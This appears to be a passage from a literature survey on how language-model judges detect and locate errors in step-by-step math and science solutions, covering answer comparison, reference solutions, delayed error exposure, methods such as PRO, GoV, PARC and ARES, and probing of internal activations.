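In *Learning Heterogeneous Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Li, Song and colleagues (2026) studied failed solutions to very hard science and general-knowledge questions by two newer models, Qwen3.8-27B and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash. They turned each located error into a separate small question and asked the model that question four times. In 84 percent of cases, the model repeated the mistake at most once. Most of these errors therefore look like slips that the model could catch by redoing the step in isolation. But a wrongly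 located error would give the same result, because the step was correct in the first place and the model would get it right again.

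## Judging a solution wrong by solving the problem again

One proposed cause of the gap is that judges reach their verdicts by solving the problem again. Such a judge compares its own result with the last line of the solution and answers "wrong" if the two differ, without checking any step.

In the pens example, the judge might work out the price of a box (24 dollars), take off 20 percent (19.20) and multiply by twelve boxes (230.40). This shows that the pupil's answer of 222.40 is wrong but not where the mistake is, because neither 24 nor 19.20 appears in the pupil's working. To find the incorrect product in step 2, the judge still has to check the pupil's steps, as it would have without solving the problem.

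On this account, how well a model judges whether a solution is wrong depends on how well it solves problems, while how well it locates the error depends on how well it reads someone else's working. A model that is better at solving problems than at reading working will therefore be better at detecting errors than at locating them.

### What comparing answers predicts

Suppose a judge does nothing but compare answers. Let *p* be the probability that its own answer is right, and *q* the probability that its answer, when wrong, matches the answer of a wrong solution. Then

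correct solutions accepted = *p*,

wrong solutions rejected = 1 − (1 − *p*) × *q*.

Two wrong answers rarely match when the answer can be any number, so *q* is usually small. With *p* = 0.4 and *q* = 0.1, the judge rejects 94 percent of wrong solutions, although it can't solve most of the problems. It also rejects 60 percent of correct solutions. Poor solving ability therefore reduces the judge's accuracy far more on correct solutions than on wrong ones.

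Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) found roughly this pattern in *Variation in Verification*. They had 14 open models and GPT-4o judge one another's solutions, including solutions to 2,347 mathematical problems, and counted a solution as correct if its final answer was right. On harder problems the judges accepted fewer of the correct solutions, but the share of wrong solutions they rejected showed no clear trend. On some hard reasoning questions with only a few options, the judges did worse than guessing. Zhou and colleagues explain this by answer comparison too. If a question has three options and the judge always picks a wrong one, it rejects every correct solution and accepts about half of the wrong ones, because there are only two wrong options (*p* = 0 and *q* = 0.5).

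*q* should also rise when the judge and the author make the same mistakes. *When Does Verification Pay Off?* (Lu, Teehan and colleagues, 2025) compared 21 models as solvers and verifiers. Better solvers were generally more accurate verifiers, but they were also more likely to accept a wrong solution if they or a model from the same family had written it. This bias is consistent with verifiers comparing the solution's answer with their own, but a preference for familiar reasoning would also produce it.

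Comparing final answers can't detect errors, such as planted ones, that leave the answer correct. *PRIME* (2026), a test of verifiers in mathematics and engineering, includes a solution that reaches the correct value of 4π by coincidence. A verifier that checked only the final answer accepted it.

A judge grading a proof has no final answer to compare. It can write its own proof, but two valid proofs may have no lines in common. Being able to solve the problem still seems to help. *Reliable Fine-Grained Evaluation of Natural Language Math Proofs* (2025) reports that a model grading without a reference solution or marking scheme had trouble assessing partial progress on problems it found hard to solve.

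Solving the problem correctly isn't strictly necessary, though. When Pandit and colleagues had three frontier models judge their own Hard2Verify solutions, each model labelled a larger share of steps correctly than it had written correctly. A judge that called every step correct would have had an accuracy equal to the share of correct steps, so each model must have flagged more wrong steps than correct ones.

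Results on Hard2Verify also suggest that comparing final answers can explain only part of the gap. Only a little over 40 of the benchmark's solutions are to problems with a short final answer. Gemini 2.5 Pro misplaced the error in 62 of the solutions it rejected, so it must have rejected at least about 20 of them on some basis other than comparing final answers.

### Do judges really do this?

The most direct evidence comes from the judges' written reasoning. Zhou and colleagues had GPT-4.1-mini read GPT-4o's judgments of correct solutions and check whether GPT-4o had written its own solution and whether that solution contained a mistake. On hard problems, 39.1 percent of the judgments that wrongly rejected a correct solution contained a mistake in GPT-4o's own solution.

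In one example, Alice and Bob each have a bag with five balls in the same five colours. Alice moves a random ball into Bob's bag, then Bob moves a random ball into hers. Two of the six balls Bob chooses from have the same colour, and the bags end up with the same contents if he picks either of them, so the probability is 1/3. GPT-4o, as judge, agreed with the solution that there were six possible outcomes and two favourable ones, but then rejected it because its own answer was 1/5, which contradicted the steps it had just accepted.

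The 39.1 percent figure is a loose measure of re-solving, however, because GPT-4.1-mini was told to count even a partial or implied claim about what is true as a solution. A judge that checks the pupil's second step and writes "96 × 3 is 288" would therefore count as having solved the problem, although a careful reader checking each step would do the same. The other 61 percent of wrongful rejections also need a different explanation.

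Judges also sometimes fail to re-solve a problem when doing so would have helped. Another example asks for the probability that two numbers, each chosen at random from the first six primes, have an even sum. Llama-3.1-8B wrote a self-contradictory solution that ended at 100 percent. Qwen2.5-72B, acting as the judge, rejected it and worked out the right answer, 13/18. GPT-4o's solution was tidier but left out the case where both numbers are 2, which gave 25/36. Qwen2.5-72B accepted that solution and repeated the mistake in its review.

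Models often seem to judge a solution by following its argument instead of comparing its answer with their own. On the same set of problems, Qwen2.5-72B rejected 68 percent of Llama-3.1-8B's wrong solutions but only 17 percent of those by Qwen3-32B, a stronger model. If it had relied on comparing answers, it would have had to reach the same wrong answer as Qwen3-32B on the other 83 percent, which is hard to believe. More likely, it followed the argument in those solutions and found it convincing.

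In *Process Reward Models That Think*, Khalifa, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) asked reasoning models to check solutions step by step. Some tried to solve the problem from scratch instead, which could leave a reply with no usable verdict. In one transcript, a 14-billion-parameter model objected to step 6 of a solution about a continued fraction, then calculated the fraction itself. It got the correct value, √2, by algebra and 1 + √2 by a faulty numerical check, then repeatedly tried to reconcile the two without making progress.

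Researchers could run a cleaner test by having the judge solve every problem beforehand, in a separate conversation, and then checking whether its verdicts match those it would reach by comparing each solution's answer with its own. They could also delete the last line of each solution, which should lower the accuracy of a judge that compares answers much more than that of one that reads the steps. Either test should also record where the judge places the error. Zhou and colleagues collected only verdicts, so their results show that some judges re-solve problems but not that this is why they misplace errors.

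### Supplying the right answer

Srivatsa and colleagues come closest to testing the explanation, by removing the need to solve the problem. Every solution in their study is wrong and the prompt asks for the step with the first mistake, so the models don't have to decide whether a solution is correct. The study used 1,002 wrong solutions to school problems from VtG and 2,077 wrong solutions to competition problems from PRM800K. Each of six models saw the problem and the wrong solution in three conditions: alone, with the reference solution, and with a corrected copy of the wrong solution.

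The table gives the percentage of first errors located. The averages are calculated from the published scores.

| Model | VtG, alone | VtG, reference | VtG, corrected copy | PRM800K, alone | PRM800K, reference | PRM800K, corrected copy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama3-70B | 42.5 | 49.5 | 61.3 | 19.6 | 24.1 | 33.0 |
| Llama3.1-70B | 49.1 | 58.0 | 64.2 | 24.5 | 34.2 | 38.4 |
| Llama3.1-405B | 49.9 | 62.4 | 64.8 | 24.1 | 39.5 | 47.9 |
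| GPT-4o | 54.5 | 63.6 | 64.6 | 39.3 | 43.7 | 49.4 |
| LearnLM-1.5-Pro | 54.9 | 64.1 | 63.7 | 42.5 | 49.7 | 51.1 |
| Qwen2.5-72B-Math | 45.0 | 30.4 | 19.1 | 21.9 | 28.5 | 21.5 |
| Average | 49.3 | 54.7 | 56.3 | 28.6 | 36.6 | 40.2 |
| Average without Qwen | 50.2 | 59.5 | 63.7 | 30.0 | 38.3 | 44.0 |

Some of this evidence supports the answer-comparison account. Llama3.1-405B solved 92 percent of the VtG problems by itself, so it could have rejected nearly all the wrong solutions by comparing answers. But without help it located only half of the errors.

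Solving a particular problem also did little to help a model find the error in a solution to it. Srivatsa and colleagues measured this with the φ coefficient, which is 0 for no association and 1 for a perfect one, and the highest value for any model and condition was 0.13. Some of these associations were statistically significant, but all were weak. (Zhang and colleagues reported a much stronger link between solving and assessing, but their result may come from a numbering error.)

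The reference solution raised the average by only 5 points on VtG and 8 on PRM800K. Even without Qwen, which did unusually badly, the models still mislocated 40 percent of the VtG errors and 62 percent of the PRM800K errors when given the full correct solution. So being unable to solve the problem can't be the main obstacle. Answer comparison explains how a judge can reach a verdict without locating the error, but not why it fails to locate the error when it knows there is one and can see a correct solution.

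The format of the replies may be partly to blame. The prompts asked for only the step number, and their worked examples gave only that, so the models had to compare two solutions without writing anything down. These models all date from 2024 or earlier, and the reasoning models that von Recum and colleagues tested were much better at locating errors in simple tasks. Rerunning this experiment with a current reasoning model would show how much of the problem remains, but nobody seems to have done so.

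### Why the two solutions have to line up

A reference solution is easy to use if it follows the same steps as the solution under review, but Srivatsa and colleagues give an example in which it doesn't. A space station has 72 rooms in three identical cylinders, each with 12 bedrooms, 7 bathrooms and some kitchens, and the task is to find the total number of kitchens. The reference solution divides 72 by 3 to get 24 rooms per cylinder, subtracts 12 and 7 to get 5 kitchens, and multiplies by 3 to get 15. The student calls the number of kitchens per cylinder *x*, sets up 57 + 3*x* = 72 and correctly finds *x* = 5 in five steps. In step 6, the student wrongly gives 5 as the number of kitchens in the whole station.

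The two solutions differ starting at the first line, and the first few differences are harmless. To use the reference, a model has to work out that the student's *x* is the same quantity as the 5 in the second reference step, and that the student never multiplied it by 3.

Using a corrected copy removes this work. A model receives the problem, the reference solution and the student's solution, with instructions to rewrite the student's solution and change only what is wrong. The same model then compares the copy with the original and names the first wrong step. In the space station problem, steps 1 to 5 stay the same and step 6 becomes 3 × 5 = 15, so the first real change places the error in step 6.

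Srivatsa and colleagues scored the similarity in meaning between each reference and the student's solution up to the first error. On VtG, the original reference solutions scored 89.5 out of 100 and the corrected copies about 95 to 96. The researchers also trained a statistical model to predict which errors the judges would locate. Textual similarity was its most important input, with 17.9 percent of the total importance, while whether the judge could solve the problem accounted for only 1.1 percent. These percentages may exaggerate the difference, because this kind of importance score tends to favour inputs that can take many values over yes-or-no ones. The stronger evidence is that four of the six models did better with the corrected copy than with the reference on both collections.

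The method fails badly when the correction is wrong. Two people checked 90 sampled copies. For five of the models, at least 93 percent were correct, but for Qwen2.5-72B-Math only about 70 percent were. That model often left the student's first error in place and then added false or contradictory steps later so that the solution would still end at the reference answer. The first change therefore came after the real error. When Qwen used its own corrected copies, its accuracy on VtG fell from 45 percent to 19, about the same as picking a step at random. In the example that Srivatsa and colleagues examined, Qwen could solve the problem by itself, including the step it had failed to correct.

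Models failed to locate many errors even when they had good copies. If a copy is correct and keeps the student's text up to the error, a simple program could find the error by reporting the first changed line. The five better models scored below 65 percent on VtG, so some of the failures probably occur when the model compares the two texts. Scoring such a program on the same copies would show how many.

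### When the judge expects a different solution

A reference solution can also bias a model against a correct solution that uses a different method. In *Ask-Before-Detection*, Li, Xu and colleagues (2024) call this conformity bias, a tendency to judge conventional solutions more accurately than equally valid alternatives.

The researchers took 200 GSM8K problems with their standard solutions and had GPT-4o turn each solution into a single expression, rearrange it without changing its value, and write a new solution from the result. For the pens, 12 × 8 × 3 × 0.8 could become 12 × (8 × 3 × 0.8), giving the solution that starts with the discounted price of a box. A graduate student picked the best of three alternatives for each problem. The researchers then planted four types of error in each solution, which made 2,000 test cases including the correct versions. A model had to name the wrong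 step and the type of error, or recognize that there was no error.

The test covered ten models, a smaller and a larger one from each of five families. On average they scored about 7 points lower on the alternative solutions, even though they were instructed to accept any reasonable method. The table shows the average scores of the five larger models, in percent, calculated from the published results.

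| What the judge sees besides the solution | Standard solutions | Alternative solutions |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 54 | 46 |
| The standard solution | 76 | 55 |
| The correct version of the same solution | 76 | 76 |
| A reference that the judge writes itself | 65 | 60 |

Showing the standard solution widened the difference from 8 points to 22. Li, Xu and colleagues conclude that a mismatched reference amplifies the bias, but these models' scores on alternatives also rose, by 9 points. The difference widened because their scores on standard solutions rose by much more. In the third row, the judge compares a damaged text with the undamaged original, an advantage no real marker would have.

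The scores also don't measure how often a judge rejects a valid alternative solution, because the published averages combine the correct cases with the four fifths that contain an error. The paper gives an example of a correct alternative that every model wrongly faulted, but most of the 7-point difference could come from judges giving the wrong location or description for real errors.

#### Re-solving along the pupil's path

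The last row of the table is the remedy that gives *Ask-Before-Detection* its name. The model separates the facts of the problem from the question, then turns the conclusion of each step into a question. For the pupil's solution, these might be how many pens there are, what they cost before the discount, how much the discount is, and what the customer pays. The model answers them from the facts, getting 96, 288, 57.60 and 230.40, and uses these answers as its reference. It can now compare the pupil's 278 with 288, which locates the error as well as showing that the solution is wrong.

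This is still re-solving, so it depends on how well the model solves problems. Srivatsa and colleagues supplied the reference solution for that reason. A missing step is also harder to catch this way, because the model has no conclusion to turn into a question. For the larger models, the gap in scores between standard and alternative solutions shrank from about 8 points to 5, and to under 4 when the models also had to reason step by step. For the smaller models, the gap grew slightly, although their scores on both kinds of solution improved.

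A blunter option is to forbid re-solving. One of the grading prompts in *AgentV-RL* (2026) has the judge inspect the given steps and bans "a fresh full solution". Khalifa and colleagues instead fine-tuned four reasoning models on 1,000 written checks that went through a solution step by step and whose labels matched human ones. All four models became better at locating errors in the Olympiad-level parts of ProcessBench, though some of the improvement came from fewer unusable replies.

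Another approach is to use separate judges for the answer and the steps. In *Solving Inequality Proofs with Large Language Models* (2025), a single judge that assessed both agreed poorly with human labels on 80 solutions. A judge that checked only the final answer agreed almost perfectly, and four others, each checking for one kind of faulty step, also did well.

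## Errors that become visible later than they are made

A judge can also check every step and still blame the wrong one, because a mistake may look reasonable where it occurs and cause an obvious problem only later. Suppose a class of 30 pupils has 4 more girls than boys, and the question is how many girls there are. A pupil writes:

1. Half of 30 is 15, so there are 15 boys.
2. There are 4 more girls than boys, so there are 15 + 4 = 19 girls.
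3. Boys and girls together make 15 + 19 = 34 pupils.

The total of 34 contradicts the question, so a judge may name step 3 as the error, although the addition there is correct. The mistake is in step 1, because halving the class gives the number of boys only if there are as many girls as boys, and this class has 13 boys and 17 girls. A judge that names step 3 is right that the solution is wrong, but the step it names only repeats the earlier error.

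If errors become visible later than they are made, judges would be expected to place them too late in the solution. In the model of independent step checks, by contrast, false alarms mostly lead judges to place errors too early. Some judges tend to place them too late, as Claude Sonnet 4 did in Pandit and colleagues' tests.

Lateness also seems to depend on the type of error. When a student had misunderstood the question, the models that Srivatsa and colleagues tested placed the error much later than it occurred. They placed errors involving missing or extra variables slightly too early, and calculation and unit-conversion mistakes neither consistently early nor consistently late. The late placement of misunderstandings fits the account, since a student who misreads a question can still write steps that agree with one another. But misreadings probably tend to happen near the start of a solution,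 and a judge that misplaces an error in step 1 can only place it later.

### How to mark the steps after an error

Many school examiners carry errors forward, so a pupil loses marks for a mistake but not for later steps that use the wrong number correctly. Pandit and colleagues expressly reject this rule for Hard2Verify. *AudioProcessBench* (2026), a test of reasoning about sound recordings, uses a rule in between. It marks a later step wrong if the step uses a false claim to advance the argument, but gives it the same error type as the original mistake. A step that merely restates the position so far still counts as correct.

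These rules give different answer keys for the pens problem, where step 2 says that 96 × 3 is 278.

| Rule | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 | Step 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Error carried forward | Correct | Wrong | Correct | Correct |
| Strict | Correct | Wrong | Wrong | Wrong |
| Inherited type | Correct | Calculation error | Calculation error, inherited | Calculation error, inherited |

Suppose one judge flags only step 2 and another flags only step 3. With errors carried forward, the first judge, which found the false product, labels all four steps correctly, and the second labels two correctly. Under the strict rule, each judge labels two steps correctly, so they get the same step score even though one found the mistake and the other found only a consequence of it. Asking each judge for the first error distinguishes them under either rule.

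Graders of proofs can give too much or too little credit for steps that follow an early error. Ospanov and colleagues describe a solution that set up its graph incorrectly and then applied Hall's theorem, which gives the condition for matching everyone in a group with a suitable partner. A model that graded the solution item by item against the marking scheme gave credit for later steps that rested on the faulty graph. *Reliable Fine-Grained Evaluation of Natural Language Math Proofs* reports a case where the grader was too harsh. One mislabelled point in o3's solution to a USA olympiad problem led the grader to treat all the later angle relations as unproven, whereas human graders would have given high partial credit.

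Sometimes the solver corrects an error, so no later step builds on it. *ReasoningFlow* (2026), a study of what reasoning models write before they answer, found on average 19 checks in mid-solution for every 6 checks of a finished answer. Corrected statements were more likely than the originals to contribute to the right final answer. A key that records the first error would still mark a corrected solution wrong at the abandoned step.

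Gan, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation*, allow for recovery by giving each step two probabilities. The break probability is the chance that the step spoils reasoning that was valid so far, and the repair probability is the chance that it fixes an outstanding error. Then

P(valid after the step) = P(valid before) × (1 − break) + P(invalid before) × repair.

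Suppose, using invented numbers, that step 2 of the pens problem has a break probability of 0.9. The reasoning is then valid with probability 0.10. If the pupil next writes "no, 96 × 3 is 288", with a repair probability of 0.8 and no chance of a new error, the probability that the reasoning is valid rises to 0.10 + 0.90 × 0.8 = 0.82. Unlike the usual key, the score indicates whether an error is still outstanding. Gan and colleagues mainly tested the method on choosing solutions and training models, so their results provide little evidence of how well it locates errors.

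### Where an error shows and where it starts

Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *The Error You See Is Not the Error You Made*, define the delay formally. They apply two yes-or-no checks to each step:

- The incoming check asks whether the problem and the steps accepted so far support this step.
- The outgoing check asks whether this step is a valid basis for the next one. The last step passes automatically.

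A forward checker uses only the incoming check and stops at the first step that fails it, which is the first rejection. The earliest exposure is the first step that fails either check. Suppose a hasty judge accepts the halving in the class problem:

| Step | Incoming check | Outgoing check |
|---|---|---|
| 1. There are 15 boys | Pass | Pass |
| 2. There are 19 girls | Pass | Fail, because the next step gives 34 pupils, not 30 |
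| 3. There are 34 pupils | Fail | Pass, as the last step |

The first rejection is at step 3 and the earliest exposure at step 2, but the source is step 1.

Wang and colleagues prove two theorems about these positions. The first is that the earliest exposure never comes after the first rejection and sometimes comes before it. It can't come after because adding candidates to a list never raises its minimum. The second is that no rule based only on the incoming checks can always find the earliest exposure. The proof compares two solutions whose steps all pass the incoming check. In one, step 1 fails the outgoing check, so the exposure is at step 1. In the other, every step also passes the outgoing check, so there is no exposure. A rule that uses only the incoming checks must give the same answer for both.

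Neither theorem addresses how to find the source of an error, as Wang and colleagues acknowledge. Both nearly restate the definition, which already makes exposure depend on the outgoing check. An earlier position also isn't always better. In the pens problem, step 1 is correct but doesn't support the false price in step 2, so it fails the outgoing check and becomes the earliest exposure. The first rejection correctly falls at step 2.

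A perfect incoming check would eliminate the delay. A step that follows from true statements is true, so the first step to fail would always be the source. A careful judge would reject step 1 of the class problem because it assumes that half the pupils are boys, which is not given in the question. The solutions in the second proof, whose steps all pass the incoming check, would be correct, and the exposure in one of them would be a false alarm. The theorems therefore matter only for judges that sometimes accept unsupported steps.

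This suggests the simpler remedy of improving the incoming check. *Graph of Verification* (Fang, Zhang et al., 2025) proposes a forward checker called GoV, which has the model judge one piece of the solution at a time. In the paper's example, a man buys snowshoes for six dogs at 12 dollars a pair. The solution counts 24 legs, buys a pair for each leg and arrives at 288 dollars. A model that read the whole solution at once accepted every paragraph. When the model judged the paragraphs separately, it rejected the third because a pair covers two legs, and it didn't need to see any later step to do so.

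### Tracing the error back with PRO

Wang and colleagues' method, PRO (Progression-aware Reasoning Origin), starts from the earliest exposure to find the error's source. It prompts an existing model and needs no training.

1. **Two-way checks.** The model applies the incoming and outgoing checks to each step in order.
2. **Finer splitting.** If a step passes the incoming check but fails the outgoing one, the model splits it and the next step into smaller pieces and checks them again. PRO moves on if this resolves the conflict. If the conflict remains, or if a step fails the incoming check, PRO stops there and records the position. If it reaches the end without stopping, it accepts the solution.
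3. **Shortlist of suspects.** The model reads the whole solution and lists up to five steps that might be the source. PRO makes sure that the recorded position is among them.
4. **Trial repair.** The model rewrites each suspect, given the steps before it, and PRO applies both checks to the new version.
5. **Final choice.** The model sees the solution, the recorded position, the suspects and the results of the repairs, and chooses the source. If it names a step outside the shortlist, PRO falls back on the recorded position.

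The trial repair, as Wang and colleagues define it, can count against the step where the error was made. Suppose steps 2 and 3 of the pens problem are under suspicion. Repairing step 2 changes 278 to 288, but step 3 still takes 20 percent of 278, so the repaired step should fail the outgoing check. Rewriting step 3 would leave it unchanged, since 20 percent of 278 is 55.60, and it would pass both checks. The results then favour step 3, which only inherited the error. The model can still choose step 2 in the end, but the trial repair helps only if the model works out why the correct repair failed.

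PRO also requires many model calls. If each operation takes one call, a five-step solution can need about 20, compared with at most five for GoV. A fair test of looking ahead would compare PRO with a forward checker that uses the same number of calls to recheck its own decisions, but none of the baselines does this.

### How much PRO gains

On the school word problems in ProcessBench, PRO hardly improves on forward checking. The table compares PRO with GoV and with a single reading of the whole solution. The balanced F1 scores and the counts are calculated from Wang and colleagues' percentages.

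| Model | Single reading, F1 | GoV, F1 | PRO, F1 | Errors located by GoV and PRO (of 207) | Correct solutions accepted by GoV and PRO (of 193) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B | 62.6 | 79.3 | 79.1 | 141, 141 | 183, 182 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 77.1 | 82.1 | 83.2 | 147, 159 | 188, 175 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 80.0 | 86.8 | 87.4 | 165, 167 | 184, 184 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 79.4 | 79.1 | 80.1 | 142, 146 | 180, 179 |

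PRO located no more errors than GoV on Qwen2.5-32B, and only two more on DeepSeek-V3.2. On Qwen2.5-72B it located 12 more but rejected 13 more correct solutions. Its largest gain in F1 was about one point. Fang and colleagues had already run GoV on the same problems with three of these models, and it scored 78.1, 80.3 and 78.6. Wang and colleagues' scores for GoV are 0.4 to 1.8 points higher, so rerunning the baseline can change the result by as much as PRO does.

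School problems may not be the best place to look for a benefit, because their solutions are short and few steps separate an error from its consequences. Wang and colleagues' appendix also lists the competition and Olympiad-level parts of ProcessBench as test sets, but the results cover only the school problems.

The gains are larger on 450 medical explanations, half of which contain a planted error. PRO's F1 was 2 to 19 points higher than GoV's, depending on the model, but PRO also accepted fewer of the correct explanations. In one example about diabetes, the error is marked in step 2, an unsupported claim about a cause. PRO identified step 2, while GoV identified step 5, which says that the insulin-producing cells of the pancreas make furosemide, a diuretic. But the mistake about furosemide doesn't obviously follow from the claim in step 2, so step 5 may contain a separate error instead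 of exposing the earlier one.

#### The number triangle

Wang and colleagues also used a task in which they could vary how far an error travels. It starts with a row of four-digit numbers. Each new row contains the sums of neighbouring numbers in the row above, until one number remains. In half the triangles, a program changes one digit of one sum, and later sums use the false number. Wang and colleagues report F1 for Llama-3.3-70B:

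| Numbers in the first row | Additions | GoV | PRO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 99.4 | 98.4 |
| 4 | 6 | 90.6 | 94.1 |
| 6 | 15 | 72.3 | 79.8 |
| 8 | 28 | 46.6 | 56.5 |

PRO's advantage over GoV grows with the size of the triangle, reaching about 10 points. Wang and colleagues take this as evidence that looking ahead helps more when an error spreads further. However, GoV also scores lower on larger triangles, which leaves more room for improvement. PRO closes 38 percent of the gap between GoV's score and a perfect one with four starting numbers, but only 27 percent with six and 19 percent with eight.

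The task also doesn't contain the kind of error that PRO is meant to find. Fang and colleagues, who designed the task, give an example in which the false line is 22218 + 21091 = 43209. The correct sum is 43309, so a judge can find the error from that line alone. A forward checker that misses such a line does so because its arithmetic is bad, not because the error looks sound in context. With stronger checking, forward verification is enough. In Fang and colleagues' tests with eight starting numbers, GoV scored 91.4 on Qwen2.5-32B and 98.1 on Qwen2.5-72B. A single reading by the 72B model scored only 49.5, so nearly all the improvement came from judging each addition separately.

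#### Removing parts of PRO

To find out which parts of PRO matter, Wang and colleagues removed them in turn and retested it on the school problems with Qwen2.5-32B.

| Version | Errors located | F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Full PRO | 68.1% | 79.1 |
| Without the outgoing check | 58.9% | 69.3 |
| Without finer splitting | 50.7% | 64.5 |
| Without the shortlist and final choice | 44.9% | 57.8 |
| Without all three | 56.3% | 68.6 |

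Every part appears to help, the shortlist and final choice most. But this is the one model on which PRO doesn't beat GoV. With all three parts removed, PRO should be a forward checker much like GoV, yet it scores more than 10 points below GoV's 79.3. The parts may mostly be making up for a weak starting point.

The figures also don't fit the published algorithm. PRO draws up its shortlist only after it has decided to reject a solution, so removing the shortlist can't change the share of correct solutions it accepts. Yet the scores imply that this share fell from 94 percent to 81 percent. The versions must also differ in some other way, which makes it hard to attribute the improvement to any one part.

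A more direct test of the idea behind PRO would be to check whether later steps help a judge recognize an earlier error. For the condition without later steps, researchers could use a prompt from Yeadon and colleagues, in which the judge sees the solution only up to the current step and gives the probability that this step introduces the first error. They could then compare those probabilities with the judge's answers when it sees the whole solution. If later contradictions help, the judge should be more likely to identify the 15 boys in step 1 as an error after reading about the 34 pupils in step 3.

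### Checking a step against what it depends on

Another remedy is to hide the irrelevant parts of a solution. Mukherjee, Chinta and colleagues (2025), in *Premise-Augmented Reasoning Chains Improve Error Identification in Math Reasoning with LLMs*, link each step to its premises, the smallest set of earlier statements needed to check it. In the pens problem, the price before the discount depends on the number of pens, and the final bill depends on both that price and the discount. Their method, PARC, has three stages:

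1. A model lists the premises of each step. The stronger models found more than 90 percent of the true premises on school problems.
2. The model checks the step's calculations without seeing anything else. It then checks separately whether the step follows from the question and the premises, under an instruction to assume that the premises are correct.
3. A program follows the links. If a step passed its own checks but depends on a faulty one, the program labels it an accumulation error.

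In the pens problem, the model only needs to find the false product in step 2, and the program then labels steps 3 and 4. A later line that used only the number of pens would still be correct, because it doesn't depend on the price. An examiner who carries errors forward also separates steps that depend on an earlier error from steps that don't.

Accumulation errors are common. In the 607 solutions that Mukherjee and colleagues used for testing, 741 steps had only an inherited error and 764 contained a mistake of their own. The table gives the percentage of steps that two models labelled correctly in natural wrong solutions to school problems.

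| Model | What it sees | Correct steps | Steps with their own error | Accumulation errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-70B | All earlier steps | 96.8 | 60.9 | 12.0 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | Premises only | 88.8 | 75.3 | 57.5 |
| GPT-4o | All earlier steps | 95.8 | 48.2 | 13.2 |
| GPT-4o | Premises only | 94.2 | 55.1 | 44.9 |

The largest gains, of 32 to 46 points, are on accumulation errors. Much of this comes from the program, since the model no longer has to recognize an inherited error. The baseline was also at a disadvantage because its instructions listed accumulation errors as a possible label but told the model to "focus ONLY on whether the current step is valid". A model that followed this instruction would label a valid step correct even if it relied on a false premise.

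The gains on steps with their own error, 14 points for Llama-3.1-70B and 7 for GPT-4o, matter more for localization because the first error is always in one of these steps. It isn't clear how much of the gain comes from hiding irrelevant steps, because PARC also replaces one general question with two narrower ones. Asking those two questions while showing all the earlier steps would separate the effects.

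PARC also raises more false alarms. On entirely correct solutions to competition problems, the share of steps that Llama-3.1-70B labelled correctly fell from 96 to 78 percent, and GPT-4o's fell from 99 to 92 percent. This may explain why PARC does less well at locating the first error, since a single false alarm before the real error gives the wrong location.

Later comparisons on ProcessBench are mixed. In Wang and colleagues' tests on school problems, PARC scored 6 points higher than a single reading on Qwen2.5-32B, about the same on DeepSeek-V3.2, and about 5 points lower on Qwen2.5-72B and Llama-3.3-70B. Fang and colleagues also give results for competition problems, where PARC beat a single reading on all three models by 6 to 17 points. GoV beat PARC in all these comparisons. Fang and colleagues think PARC's weak point is its list of premises, because a model that leaves one out may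 reject a sound step. GoV avoids this on ordinary written solutions by showing the model every paragraph it has accepted so far.

#### Removing doubtful premises

PARC has the model assume that the premises are true. *Probabilistic Soundness Guarantees in LLM Reasoning Chains* (You, Xue and colleagues, 2025) introduces ARES, which instead removes premises that are probably false. ARES goes through a solution many times. On each pass, it keeps a step as a premise for later ones with a probability equal to the support that step gets from the earlier steps it kept. A step's score is its average support over all the passes. If 96 × 3 = 278 has a support of 0.1, ARES keeps it in about one pass in ten. A later step that takes 20 percent of 278 is supported only in those passes, so its score is also about 0.1.

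On artificial logic puzzles from which You and colleagues had removed a rule that the reasoning needed, ARES with GPT-4o-mini scored an F1 of 90 for labelling steps, compared with 63 for a judge that read the whole chain. But these puzzles use the strict rule, so a judge is marked wrong for accepting a step that only inherits an error. In the example that You and colleagues print, the whole-chain judge correctly rejects the step that uses the missing rule, and its only mistake is to accept the next step, which applies a real rule to the false result. ARES rejects both steps, so the two methods agree on where the error starts.

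On PRMBench, ARES and the whole-chain judge both scored 64. On DeltaBench, a collection of long model-written solutions, ARES scored 71, compared with 70 for a simpler method that checks each step against everything preceding it. The ARES paper explains that inherited errors are less common in such material and that annotators don't always mark them.

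## What a model's internal activity reveals about errors

All the evidence so far comes from what judges write. A model might also compute information about an error that it leaves out of its answer, much as in the discriminator-critique gap, where a model can detect a flaw but can't describe it. A judge that misidentifies the step containing the error might still encode the correct location internally. The remedy would then be to extract that information, whereas a judge that lacks it would need to get better at checking solutions.

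As a model reads or writes, each of its layers computes a list of numbers, called activations, for every word or word fragment. A probe is a small classifier trained to predict something from activations, such as whether a solution is wrong. Researchers often score probes by AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen wrong solution gets a higher error score than a randomly chosen correct one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1.

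A circuit is the small part of a network that carries out a particular task. To test whether a part matters, researchers use activation patching: they copy its activations from one run of the model into another and see whether the output changes. A probe alone can show that the activations contain some information, but not that the model uses it.

### Reading an error at the equals sign

*Probing for Arithmetic Errors in Language Models* (Sun, Stolfo and Sachan, 2025) tested Gemma 2 2B, a small Google model, on addition problems such as 327 + 471. Probes read the model's activations at the equals sign, just before it wrote the result. Some predicted the first digit the model was about to write, and others predicted the first digit of the true sum. In the last layers, the best probes of both kinds were right more than 90 percent of the time, although the model got half of the 800 problems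 wrong. So when the model was about to write a wrong digit, its activations often contained the right one too.

In an early layer, probes could already read the digits of the two numbers almost perfectly, but they could read the sum only in later layers. This suggests that the probes weren't doing the addition themselves. Sun and colleagues think the model has already computed partial, noisy information about the result, which the probes refine.

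If the predicted output differs from the predicted correct digit, the model is probably about to make a mistake. Most error detectors built on this idea, or trained directly to predict mistakes, were over 90 percent accurate on single sums. On school problems that needed only addition, with each step written as an equation, they reached 80 to 90 percent in the model's later layers. Detectors trained only on single sums did about as well on these problems.

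This signal does apply to a particular step, because each prediction concerns the equation the model is about to complete. But in the earlier model of independent step checks, a detector that correctly classifies 85 percent of good steps and 85 percent of bad ones locates an error at step 3 only 61 percent of the time. The signal also covers only calculation errors, so a solution that correctly adds the wrong numbers would pass.

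Even when a detector located an error correctly, the model rarely corrected it. One detector flagged 200 of 685 steps, and 178 of those were wrong. When told that a flagged step looked suspicious and asked to redo the sum, the model corrected 21 of the 178 wrong steps and left all 22 correct ones unchanged.
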